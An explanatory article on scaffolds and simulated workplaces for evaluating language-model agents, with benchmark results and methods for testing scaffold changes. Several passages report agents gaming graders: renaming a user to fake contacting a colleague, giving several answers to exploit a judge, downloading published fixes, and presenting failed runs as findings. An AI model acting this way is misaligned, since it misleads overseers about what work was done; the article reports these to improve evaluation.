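# Scaffolding for language-model agents in professional work: simulated workplaces, tools, tables and reasoning aids

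## What a scaffold is and what it is meant to fix

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. On its own it cannot open a file, look up a figure or send an email, so engineers run it in a loop. The model picks an action, software carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks again until it stops. A model running in such a loop is an agent. The scaffold is everything around the model that makes the loop work, including the tools, instructions, documents, checks and the program that runs them. Many people call it a "harness" or "wrapper" instead, and Gundlach, Brown and colleagues use all three terms in their comparison of scaffolds across a set of public benchmarks.

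Companies now build agents for work in finance, law, medicine and ordinary offices. To test these agents, and sometimes to train them, they also build simulated workplaces. These are resettable copies of a work setting, with its files, applications and rules, where an agent can make mistakes without real consequences.

### The agent loop

Suppose an analyst asks an agent which of two retailers, Harrow and Pell (both invented), had the higher operating margin last year, and by how much. Operating margin is operating income divided by revenue. To answer, the agent needs figures from two annual filings, each perhaps two hundred pages long, and has to do a small calculation.

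Before the model produces anything, the software assembles a block of text containing standing instructions (the "system prompt"), the analyst's question, and a description of each tool, which is a function the model can call. For example, one tool might search for filings, another might open a page, and a third might run a short Python program.

| Step | What the model writes | What the software does |
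|---|---|---|
| 1 | A request to search for Harrow's latest annual filing | Runs the search and adds the results to the record |
| 2 | A request to open the page with Harrow's income statement | Fetches the page, converts it to text and adds it |
| 3 | The same two requests for Pell, one after the other | Runs each and adds the results |
| 4 | A program that divides 484 by 4,400 and 250 by 2,500 (millions of dollars) | Runs the program and adds the output, 0.11 and 0.10 |
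| 5 | "Harrow, by one percentage point", with no tool request | Finds no request, ends the loop and delivers the answer |

The model produces only text. A tool request is text in an agreed format that names a tool and supplies its inputs. The software finds the request, checks that the agent may use that tool, and runs it. If the request is malformed, the software returns an error message as the result, and the model can try again on the next turn. Formats vary, and in one general-purpose scaffold that Gundlach and colleagues studied, the model takes every action, including web searches, by writing Python code.

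The model also keeps nothing between calls. The software stores the record and sends all of it back each time, which gets expensive. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens (word pieces, the unit in which models take in text), the record holds 100,000 tokens after 50 turns. Because every call includes all the earlier turns, the model has by then processed 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 2.55 million tokens. Providers usually discount text they have already processed, but it still adds to the cost. Most scaffolds therefore also limit turns or spending, and stop the agent at the limit. The full record of one attempt is called its trajectory, and it is the main evidence of why an attempt went wrong.

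In this case the analyst got the wrong answer, even though every step of the loop worked and the arithmetic was correct. According to a note deep in Pell's filing, its operating income of $250 million is what remains after a one-off charge of $50 million for closing stores. Analysts usually exclude such charges when they compare companies. Without the charge, Pell's margin is 300 divided by 2,500, or 12%, which puts Pell ahead.

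### The parts of a scaffold

An agent's tools determine what it can reach and change. A tool can be as narrow as a single database query or as broad as a whole computer, which the model operates through a screen, mouse and keyboard. Computer use of this kind has become practical. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task in a simulation of running times. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.

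Context management means deciding what the model sees on each call. Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take into account at once, and two long filings plus a growing record can use up much of it. The software may shorten long tool results, drop old ones, or have the model summarise the record so far and continue from the summary, which engineers call compaction. Each of these loses information. For example, a summary might keep Pell's operating income but drop the note about the store closures, the one fact that mattered. Memory partly solves this problem. The agent writes figures and page numbers to a file outside the window and can reopen the file later in the task or in the next one.

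Retrieval means finding the passages or table cells that a task needs within a larger collection. The software usually splits documents into passages, ranks them by how well they match a query, and returns the best few. A search for "Pell operating income" will probably return the income statement but may well miss a note on store closures that shares few words with the query.

Written procedures tell the model how people in a trade do a task. They range from a line in the system prompt to "skills", which are folders of instructions that an agent opens when a task needs them. One sentence would be enough for the retailer example: "When comparing margins, remove one-off charges and list each one."

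A plan is a list of steps that the model writes before it acts and that the software keeps visible to it. A check is anything that tests the work before it goes out. An ordinary program can reliably confirm that every figure in the answer appears on the page the agent cited for it, but it would have passed "Harrow, by one percentage point". A scaffold can instead have the model review its own draft, which covers more kinds of error, but the model tends to miss the same errors when reviewing as when writing.

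The scaffold can also let the model call other models. One call processes Harrow's filing, another processes Pell's, and each returns half a page of notes to the main model. This saves space in the main model's context window, and the smaller tasks can go to cheaper models. But a model given only one filing cannot detect that the two companies treat a charge differently.

Finally, the software can run the whole task several times and take the most common answer. If each attempt is right with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least two out of three are right is *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). This is 78% for *p* = 0.7 but 35% for *p* = 0.4, so voting makes a weak agent slightly worse. The calculation also depends heavily on the attempts being independent. If every attempt overlooks the note on store closures, all three will give the same wrong retailer. Voting also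 needs answers that software can compare, such as numbers, so it does not work for a thirty-page memorandum.

Researchers disagree about how much scaffolding matters compared with the model itself, and Gundlach and colleagues lacked data detailed enough to separate the contributions of the parts.

### The gap in professional work

By late 2026, AI systems had solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Their record in ordinary professional work is much more mixed.

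The research group Epoch AI tested models on the work of its own staff and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new hire would get, and one attempt per task with no human help. Epoch graded the output by hand. A score is the share of rubric items that the output met, and 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

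Newer models also fell short. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of the index that Epoch compiles from many benchmarks.

The leading models' 65% in October does not mean that they were two thirds of the way to doing the job. Hong and colleagues note that the models may have earned their points on the easier rubric items, since they could propose promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could act on. Epoch would also have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. However, the test is also biased against the models. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart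 in one try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping tasks as models master them tends to leave only tasks that no model has mastered. The test is also a small sample of professional work, with 11 tasks from one research organisation.

Results on other benchmarks vary widely. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that the best agent's success rate rose from 2.5% of projects at the benchmark's release to 15.8%, with Claude Fable 5. The newer models also had stronger scaffolding, so the rise does not show how much the models and the scaffolding each contributed. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include multi-hour tasks in investment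 banking, corporate law and consulting, which Mercor builds with its own experts. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads on these tasks with 75.5%. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI drew tasks from 44 occupations for their benchmark GDPval and found that the best models of the time were approaching the level of industry experts.

Much of the spread probably comes from how well defined and self-contained the task is. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* notes that several such benchmarks use tasks that are well defined and relatively self-contained, so high scores would imply that people delegate more of their work, not that whole jobs run without them. On Epoch's own tasks, the leading models did best on clearly specified coding and data analysis and worst where the task called for broader judgment. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found that Fable 5.2 often works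 at an expert's level but still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks. Mollick adds that these gaps are no longer a matter of simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe.

### Four causes of failure

Failures in professional work have four main causes, and each calls for a different aid.

Sometimes the model cannot reach or read the information. The search tool may not cover Pell's filings, or the filing may be a scan whose conversion to text ran two table columns together, so that the model mistakes last year's figure for this year's. The aids for this problem are better tools and data connections, cleaner parsing (turning a scanned page or PDF into usable text and tables) and better retrieval. Access problems are fairly easy to identify, because the answer comes out right once someone pastes the right page into the agent's input. Epoch gave each model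 its own workspace and a new hire's briefing, so access probably explains less of the failure there than it would in a company whose records are spread across six systems.

In other cases the model has the information but does not know the trade's procedure. For example, an experienced analyst would adjust for the store-closure charge without being told, so nobody thinks to mention it in the question. A written procedure is the obvious remedy, but it is less clear how many of these failures it can fix. When Epoch asked for a graphic and supplied many examples of its house style, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graph, while a human designer made a clean, simple chart. An explicit rule, such as one message per chart, might have worked where the examples did not. But the model may be unable to judge clutter at all, in which case no rule would help much.

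An agent can also fail when the model has the knowledge it needs, because it loses track of the task or does not check its work. Long tasks make this likely. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never recovers from an error, completes a 50-step task only about 61% of the time. In an example of missing checks from Epoch's October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the empty runs as a key finding about those models' abilities. Scale AI analysed hundreds of failed submissions from the first round of the Remote Labor Index and found that 35.7% included incomplete or malformed deliverables, such as truncated videos or empty directories. The natural aids are plans, checks and programs that set the order of the steps. A few lines of code can detect an empty directory,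 though the agent may still be unable to produce the missing files.

These causes can occur together, and then a good aid may look useless. An agent that fails to find the note on Pell's store closures gains nothing from a rule about one-off charges, and an agent that finds the note but has no such rule may well ignore it. Someone who tested each aid alone would see no improvement and might discard both.

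The remaining cause is that the model lacks the ability. In Scale AI's analysis, 45.6% of the failed submissions fell below the standard a client would accept. Lack of ability presumably explains some of those failures, and may explain some in Epoch's open-ended research tasks. This diagnosis becomes plausible once the agent has failed despite having the right pages, the right procedure and a sound check. The options are then a stronger model, further training, a specialised program for the missing step, or a person. Using a person takes more work than it may seem to because, as Hong and colleagues note, somebody still has to evaluate the agent's output and fix each mistake.

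## Building a simulated workplace

In a live office, it is hard to tell which of the four causes made an agent fail. The agent may damage real records, and any repeat attempt starts from files it has already changed. Engineers therefore test agents in simulated workplaces. Each needs a starting state, tools, rules, usually some simulated people, a grader, and a way to reset everything between attempts. Making any of these parts more realistic usually costs more or makes results harder to repeat.

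### The six parts

The starting state is everything that exists before the agent acts, such as files, databases and mailboxes. For the question about Harrow and Pell, it would include both annual filings, some irrelevant ones, and perhaps an old email in which a manager explains how the firm treats one-off charges. The most realistic way to get this material is to have professionals carry out a project and keep what they produce. For *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) put bankers, consultants and lawyers into teams that spent five to ten days on each project, sending emails, doing research and producing the deliverables. Generated data costs far less. For *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write code that produced hundreds of customers and orders, then fixed the minor bugs by hand. For *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) took objectives and context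 from real users' logs and rebuilt the workspaces with public documents and synthetic records.

Builders can give the agent real office software running on their own servers, which exposes it to real menus and pop-up windows. They can also write small functions that read or change a database. These functions run fast and behave the same way every time, but they spare the agent the difficulty of using the software. Live services are the most realistic option, but their results are the hardest to repeat, so Vidgen and colleagues turned off web search and put every file a task needs into the workspace. Even a private set of tools changes over time. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) pinned the APEX-Agents tools to their version of June 5, 2026, before a July revision added services for financial data. The public leaderboard uses the latest tools and more reasoning effort, so its scores are not directly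 comparable with the paper's.

Builders can enforce a rule in the software or only state it in a written policy. In τ-bench, a tool returns an error if the agent enters a payment method that the customer does not have. The baggage allowances appear only in the airline's policy, so the agent can book the wrong number of free bags. Real systems also let staff make this kind of mistake. A simulation can test whether an agent obeys a rule only if the software lets the agent break it and the grader can detect the breach.

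Simulated people are usually language models with a prompt that sets out an identity, some goals and some private knowledge. A fixed script would be perfectly repeatable but could not answer an unexpected question, and hired people would cost far more and behave less consistently from day to day. In *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), with GPT-4.1 in both roles, a conversation cost about 9 cents for the agent and 6 cents for the simulated customer.

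The grader can compare the final state with the correct one, run programs that check for particular results, or have another model apply a rubric. Comparing states is quick and consistent but works only for tasks with a single right outcome. A rubric can cover work such as a legal memorandum, but some of the grades will be wrong.

Finally, the software must restore everything the agent could have touched, including sent messages, its own notes and the simulated colleagues' memory of earlier chats. A reliable reset lets testers run the same tasks with and without a change to the scaffold. It also lets them measure consistency, because the agent and the simulated people both produce slightly different text each time. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure for this in τ-bench called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at a task. The older pass@k is the chance that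 at least one attempt succeeds. If *c* out of *n* recorded attempts succeeded, the estimates are

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*) and pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. Testers then average over tasks. An agent that solves a task in six of eight attempts has a pass@4 of 100% but a pass^4 of only 15/70, or 21%. Someone who can review several drafts and keep the best should look at pass@k. A company that sends every answer straight to a customer should look at pass^k.

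### A simulated company

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a software company with self-hosted open-source programs. The agent has a computer with a browser, a code editor and a command line. It can also reach the company's code repository, shared documents and project tracker, and a chat system where it can message simulated colleagues, each with a name, a job and a list of responsibilities.

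The 175 tasks cover software engineering (69 tasks), human resources, project management, administration, data science and finance. In one finance task, the agent fills in part of a US tax form for research credits, using the company's accounts, a file of wages and the official instructions. Two of the questions are ambiguous, and the agent must ask the finance director about them. The grader awards five points if all 16 answers are right and three if the agent contacted the correct director. Most graders are short Python programs, but a language model helps grade 51 tasks. Xu and colleagues cite contacting the director as an example of a step that is hard to check with a program.

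Xu and colleagues also give partial credit. To keep incomplete work from scoring too high, they set the score at half the share of points earned, plus 0.5 if the agent completes the whole task. An agent that earns four of eight points on a project-management task scores 0.25.

About 20 people spent roughly 3,000 hours building the benchmark, or about 17 hours per task. The best agent that Xu and colleagues tested, running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks at an average cost of just over $4 each. That model dates from 2025, so the figure is a poor guide to current agents. The pattern of failures may last longer. Agents did worse on administrative and financial tasks than on software engineering, although people would find many of the office tasks easier. Xu and colleagues suspect that developers have concentrated on coding, and that records of administrative work are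 private and so rarely reach training data. The benchmark is a weak test of finance, with only 12 tasks in that field, and *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) calls its coverage cursory. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) reuses the same hosted services in an environment with many more tools.

### Customer service with a policy to follow

The τ-bench family tests agents that talk to customers. The original has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. In each, a language model plays a customer with an instruction the agent can't see, and the agent has database tools and a policy document. One customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if the final database matches the correct one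 and its messages contain the required figures, $54.04 and $41.64. This check only works if each task has one correct final database, so Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times and inspected those with low success rates for ambiguity. GPT-4o, the best model in 2024, solved about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks.

Barres and colleagues gave the customer tools as well. In their telephone-support tasks, the customer has a simulated phone, and the agent must talk the customer through steps such as turning off airplane mode. They wrote small faults, each with a fix and a test, and used a program to combine them into 2,285 tasks, of which they used 114. They then ran a version without a customer, in which the agent controlled the phone itself. GPT-4.1 solved 18 percentage points more tasks this way, and OpenAI's o4-mini solved 25 points more. A test without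 a customer can therefore considerably overstate how well an agent will do in service work.

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) moved the setting to a bank with 698 internal documents and 97 tasks. The agent starts with 14 tools. Another 51 appear only in the documents, so it must find the right page before it can use them. An average task draws on about 19 documents. Shi and colleagues had models draft most of the documents from a structured list of products and features, which keeps prices and conditions consistent across pages. Two reviewers who had not written the tasks checked each one. In March the best agent solved 25.5% of the tasks. No agent exceeded 39.7% even with the necessary documents in its context, so much of the difficulty lay in applying the policies.

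### Workspaces for banking, consulting and law

APEX-Agents is Mercor's set of banking, consulting and law tasks. Its first release had 480 tasks in 33 "worlds". Each world contains the files left from one project, 166 on average, and applications for mail, chat, calendars, documents and spreadsheets. Experts estimated that an average task would take a professional almost two hours. The answer to some tasks is a single number, such as a company's price-to-earnings ratio, calculated from a valuation model and a particular set of annual accounts. Only 58 of the tasks require the agent to create or edit a file.

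A judge model grades each answer against one to ten yes-or-no criteria, and the agent must meet all of them to pass. Vidgen and colleagues compared the judge with human experts on 747 grades and found it was right 98.5% of the time. With about four criteria per task, about 6% of attempts would contain at least one wrong grade if the errors were independent. The researchers also had other experts redo 96 of the tasks from scratch, found minor problems in a tenth of those, and applied the fixes to the rest of the benchmark.

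The table shows how scores on the three kinds of workplace have changed. The latest figures are from Mercor, whose leaderboard lists the bank tasks as τ³-Banking.

| Workplace | Tasks | Main grader | Early best score | Latest best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | 175 | Programs that check milestones | 30.3% (Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025) | No newer figure here |
| τ-Knowledge bank | 97 | Comparison of final database | 25.5% (GPT-5.2, March 2026) | 59.8% (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
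| APEX-Agents | 480, later 240 | Judge model with rubric | 24.0% (Gemini 3 Flash, January 2026) | 84.2% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |

The 60-point rise in scores on APEX-Agents exaggerates the models' progress. The first scores were held down because the experts who wrote the tasks could see how leading agents answered and adjust the tasks to defeat them. In September, Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) cut the set to 80 tasks per profession and clarified them. They report in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* that the better specifications raised scores overall. Still, such changes are unlikely to explain most of the rise. On the bank tasks, the five leading models score within about four points of one another, but each score has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so their order means little.

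### Environments played by a language model

Hand-building is too slow to cover most occupations, and nobody will lend a hospital's or a power station's systems to a benchmark. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OCCUBENCH*, avoid building software altogether. A language model plays the whole environment. When the agent calls a tool, the model writes the response that real software might have returned. They define the simulator as a function

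(*s*ₜ₊₁, *o*ₜ₊₁) = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ; *c*).

Here *s*ₜ is the state of the environment at step *t*, *a*ₜ is the agent's tool call, *o*ₜ₊₁ is the response that the agent sees, and *c* is a configuration that stays fixed throughout the task. The configuration has four parts:

- a system prompt with the rules of the simulation, including how to handle errors
- a tool schema, which lists the functions the agent can call, their inputs and sample outputs
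- an initial state, such as a list of hotel rooms or waiting patients
- a state description, which explains each field (for example, that the number of free rooms falls after each booking).

The workplace's state exists only in the text of the conversation so far, not in a database, and the model simulating the workplace has to infer the current state from that text. Creating a new workplace therefore takes very little work, since it requires writing a configuration instead of a program, but the environment is only as consistent as the model simulating it.

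OccuBench has 382 tasks in 100 scenarios, including emergency triage, customs processing and train dispatch. Hu and colleagues tested 15 models from early 2026 or before. GPT-5.2 had the highest score, 79.6%, but no model led in every industry. In commerce, for example, GPT-5.2 scored 67% and Qwen 3.5 Plus scored 81%. The average industry has only 38 tasks, so many of the smaller differences are probably noise.

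Scores depended more on the simulating model than on the agent. Hu and colleagues ran eight agents on the same tasks with three different simulators. The agents averaged 67.9% with Gemini 3 Flash as the simulator, 63.4% with Qwen 3.5 Plus and 29.3% with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 was the worst simulator even though it was the best agent. The agents' rankings were more stable than their scores, with 24 of the 28 pairs of agents ranked in the same order under Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.5 Plus.

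Hu and colleagues blame the collapse on three faults in GPT-5.2's simulations. It invented two empty rooms in an emergency department, left a database specialist out of a staff list, and refused a product return because of a deadline the task did not ask it to enforce. They hold that the agent's strategy was correct in all three cases, but the traces they print clearly support this only for the refused return. In the emergency department, the task told the agent to move a patient into the room another patient had just left, and the agent used one of the invented rooms instead. In the staffing case, the agent asked for specialists of tier 3 and above, and the missing specialist was tier 2, so an accurate simulator would also have left him out. Hu and colleagues also created the tasks with Gemini 3 Flash as the simulator and discarded any that no agent could solve there, which puts every other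 simulator at a disadvantage. The 29.3% therefore reflects both bad simulation and tasks tuned to another model, and the study does not show how much each contributed.

### Rebuilding an environment from recorded traces

Companies often cannot share their internal systems but do have records of how people or agents used them. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds a simulator from such records with a method called Trace2Env. A model first turns the records into a "worldbook" that lists the possible actions and the facts worth tracking. The worldbook also contains examples of what the real system returned and general rules, with each rule linked to the records that support it.

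During a task, a language model again simulates the environment, but it can look things up in the worldbook, and the current state is stored separately from the conversation. If the agent deletes a file, for example, the model proposes an empty response and a change to the state that removes the file. Ordinary software checks the proposal against the worldbook's rules, rejects it or saves the change, and returns the response. If the agent tries to open the file twenty steps later, the saved state shows that it no longer exists.

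Long and colleagues measured fidelity in two ways. For single steps, they gave the simulator a real record up to some point, and a judge model scored how closely its next response matched the real one, from 0 to 100. Over seven environments, including a web shop and an employee-benefits portal, Trace2Env averaged 75.9, against 69.5 for the same model with an ordinary prompt. The model scored 74.4 when given the worldbook as plain text, so most of the gain came from the recorded knowledge.

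Long and colleagues learned more from testing whole tasks. An agent attempted each task in the simulation, and they then replayed its exact actions in the real environment. The tasks came from two text-based games, ALFWorld (household chores) and SciWorld (science experiments).

| Game and simulator | Agent succeeds in the real game | Agent succeeds in the simulation | Same actions succeed when replayed in the real game |
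|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, ordinary prompt | 93% | 97% | 3% |
| ALFWorld, Trace2Env | 93% | 88% | 85% |
| SciWorld, ordinary prompt | 85% | 92.5% | 45% |
| SciWorld, Trace2Env | 85% | 87.5% | 60% |

With the ordinary prompt, the simulator accepted actions that the real game would have rejected, such as a command to "put" an object down, and then continued consistently from the false result. The agent appeared to do better in the simulation than in the real game, but almost none of its actions were valid. A success rate inside a simulation is no evidence that the simulation is accurate. Replay is a much stronger test, but it needs at least temporary access to the real system, which people building these simulators usually lack. Household chores in a text game are far simpler than a bank's records, and the SciWorld result suggests that fidelity can drop quickly. Long and colleagues found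 that more records helped, at least for simulating a command line, where the score was still rising at 36 traces, the most they had.

### How a simulation misleads

A simulated customer can be too helpful. Language models tend to cooperate, and one that has read the whole scenario may volunteer a booking number before anyone asks, or accept a solution that a real customer would question. Shi and colleagues warn that many simulated users reveal what comes later in the conversation and so act as "unwitting oracles". Two signs of the problem are transcripts in which the customer knows things that only the agent should know, and scores that fall when the customer becomes less forthcoming. Barres and colleagues tested this with two personas, a patient office administrator and a retired librarian who finds technology overwhelming and shares information only when asked. Agents tended to do better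 with the administrator. Customers with no persona were about as hard as the librarian or harder, so leaving out the persona does not necessarily make a customer easier.

Simulated customers also make mistakes that count against the agent. Barres and colleagues had two people review each of 200 conversations. The customer broke its instructions or made some other error in 47% of airline conversations and 40% of retail ones. These errors made the task impossible in 13% of the airline conversations and 12% of the retail ones. In the telephone tasks, the customer made errors in 16% of conversations and made the task impossible in 6%. Barres and colleagues attribute these lower rates to the simulated phone. A customer who has to check the phone's status bar through a tool cannot easily invent what it shows. Shi and colleagues instead wrote rules for the important moments and left the rest of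 the conversation to the model. For example, the customer finds a missing card in a jacket pocket once the agent has frozen all three cards. Both methods make the customer follow the scenario more closely, but neither establishes that real customers behave like the scenario.

When a model simulates the environment, the main danger is that it invents state or contradicts itself. Signs of this are that the same agent's score changes sharply with a different simulator, or that replay fails. The remedies are to store the state in a database or ordinary software, to check that every task is still solvable after a change of simulator, and to read a sample of failed attempts before blaming the agent. Hand-built workplaces have a milder form of the problem, because different people may write the task and the data. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) used three models to audit τ³-Bench, the latest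 version of the customer-service benchmark. For agreement between the task description and the behaviour the grader expects, the airline tasks scored a perfect 1.00 and the retail tasks scored 0.83. Some of the expected behaviour may depend on facts that are in the shared database but missing from the description.

Graders can reward an agent that has not done the work. In TheAgentCompany, an agent that could not find the colleague it was supposed to question changed another user's name to that colleague's. A grader that checked only for a message to someone of that name would have accepted a message to the renamed user. Yao and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in τ-bench, where an agent could violate the policy by processing a return without the customer's confirmation and still leave the database in the correct state.

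In July, Mercor found that models were raising their scores on APEX-Agents by giving several answers to questions with one right answer, because the judge checked only whether the correct one was present. Bennett and colleagues call this "scattergunning". They rewrote the tasks so that each has a single answer, told the models that hedged answers would score zero, and built a new judge using 1,407 grades assigned by hand. Under the new judge, some older models lost more than 20% on the benchmark's main score despite the warning. The stricter judge also wrongly rejects more correct items, 8.0% compared with 5.3% for the simpler one. This seems a reasonable trade for a benchmark, but the errors matter more when developers use the grader to train agents, because training reinforces whatever the grader accepts.

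Harness-Bench uses programs instead of a judge model to score work. Each task has three to seven separately scored parts, and tampering with protected files, leaking sensitive data or taking a prohibited action reduces the whole score to zero. Yao and colleagues also ran a reference solution for all 300 tasks to confirm that correct work earns full marks. However, the programs inspect only the final files and records, so an agent that used an improper method without leaving traces there would still pass. Reading trajectories catches some of these cases. Shi and colleagues reviewed every recorded attempt for shortcuts after their experiments.

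Simulated data is usually tidier than real data. The bank's documents in τ-Knowledge agree with one another because they come from one structured list, and the policies in τ-bench are deliberate simplifications. Real document stores contain outdated versions, contradictions and missing pages. An agent that never meets such problems in testing can look much more dependable than it is. OccuBench provides the best measure of this. Hu and colleagues told the simulator to produce faults twice per task, each lasting two tool calls. Visible errors, such as a timeout, lowered the average score of nine leading models from 67.5% to 62.6%. Silent faults, such as a list with most of its entries missing, lowered it to 53.4%, and lowered the score of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 from 64.1% to 40.6%. The agents could usually retry after an error message but often failed to notice that a plausible response was incomplete.

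Builders can make a simulated workplace messy on purpose. In one Harness-Bench task, a revised CV replaces an older one, but a declaration sent with the older CV remains valid, so the agent must keep the revised CV and the declaration. For APEX-Agents 1.1, Bennett and colleagues put details that settle an ambiguity, such as which convention the firm uses, in emails and other files instead of stating them all in the questions. They told the models that such information might be there. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages in 93.1% of its attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3 did so in only about 15%. Those two models scored much better when they searched.

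## Testing whether a scaffold helps

GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 scored better on APEX-Agents 1.1 when they searched the firm's messages, but instructing them to search might not raise their scores. They may have searched mainly on tasks that were easier for them. To find out whether the instruction helps, testers have to run the same model on the same tasks with and without it, enough times to tell a real effect from luck.

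### Setting up the comparison

The first step is to keep the model and tasks fixed and change one part of the scaffold. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two versions of a scaffold for a coding agent with a small context window of 20,480 tokens. The agent solved 43 of 169 tasks with the version that kept the full conversation, and 72 with the version that shortened old tool results as the window filled. Since the model and tasks were the same, only the scaffold or chance can explain the difference. However, the second version also intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled, so the comparison does not show how much the shortening contributed.

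The test should use the model that will do the work, because a change in scaffold can affect one model much more than another. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested five scaffolds on banking conduct rules, with 156 cases for each pairing of model and scaffold. Averaged over four models, accuracy ranged from 87.3% to 92.1% across the scaffolds. But Qwen3.8-flash-next scored 93.6% when the scaffold included a reviewer and 82.1% when the agent could reach the policy only through search.

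A test with fixed tasks must also keep agents from finding the answers. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared three coding scaffolds on public software bugs. When the agents had web access, those using DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access.

Testers should then run every task both with and without the change. Tasks differ widely in difficulty, so this keeps one version from getting an easier set. It also shows where the change does harm. *The Regression Tax* (2026) counts gains (tasks that failed without the change and passed with it) and regressions (the reverse), then subtracts to get the net effect. Twelve gains and ten regressions give the same net effect as two gains and no regressions, but in the first case a company would want to know what the ten new failures have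 in common before adopting the change.

Some of those failures may be due to chance, so testers need to repeat each attempt, both with and without the change. Liu and Han reran their setups with nothing changed. On 45 hard tasks, the median rerun changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks. Swapping the scaffold also changed 13%, and swapping the model changed 26%. A chance difference in a single run can easily look like a real effect. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 tasks, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, one trailed another by 3.4 points, a statistically significant gap. Over both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

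### From attempts to an interval

Testers should average the results of the attempts within each task before comparing tasks. If a firm adds the rule about one-off charges to its agent's instructions and tries it on five invented tasks, with four attempts at each, it would have five averages to compare.

| Task | Passes without the rule | Passes with the rule | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
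| 1 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | +25 |
| 3 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | +50 |
| 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | +50 |
| 5 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | −25 |
| Average | 50% | 70% | +20 |

Four attempts at task 3 mostly provide information about that task, so the 20 attempts on each side should not count as 20 separate pieces of evidence. In a study of data-analysis tasks described below, three attempts at the same task all had the same result 93.4% of the time, so counting each attempt separately would have made the results look much more certain than they were.

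The firm wants to know whether the rule will help on other tasks of this kind, so the interval has to account for which tasks happened to be in the test. The usual method, the bootstrap, picks five tasks at random from the five, putting each one back before picking the next, and averages their differences. One sample might contain tasks 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, which average 0. Another might contain tasks 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4, which average +45. Over thousands of samples, the middle 95% of the averages run from −5 to +45 points, so the rule could be very useful or slightly harmful. With so few tasks, even the interval is rough.

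Repeating attempts narrows the interval only up to a point. With *n* tasks and *k* attempts per task on each side, the variance of the average difference is roughly

(*B* + *W*/*k*) / *n*,

where *B* is how much the true effect varies from task to task and *W* is the noise between attempts at the same task. More attempts reduce only *W*. More tasks reduce both.

The share of tasks whose outcome changes between two runs gives a quick estimate of how many tasks a test needs. If two equally good scaffolds get different outcomes on a share *d* of *n* tasks in single runs, the standard error of the difference in their pass rates is about √(*d*/*n*). When *d* is 13%, the standard error is 5.4 points for 45 tasks and 1.7 points for 445, so chance alone will often produce a gap of several points on the smaller set. Liu and Han calculated that a 45-task test would detect a true difference of 13 points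 only about half the time, while a 445-task test would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five.

### Gain and cost

The firm's rule raised the pass rate from 50% to 70%, a gain of 20 percentage points. This is the plainest measure and should always appear, along with the two pass rates. Some studies add normalised gain, which divides the gain by the room left to improve:

*g* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₀),

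where *p*₀ is the pass rate without the change and *p*₁ the pass rate with it. Here *g* is 0.20/0.50, or 40%. The rule closed two fifths of the gap to a perfect score.

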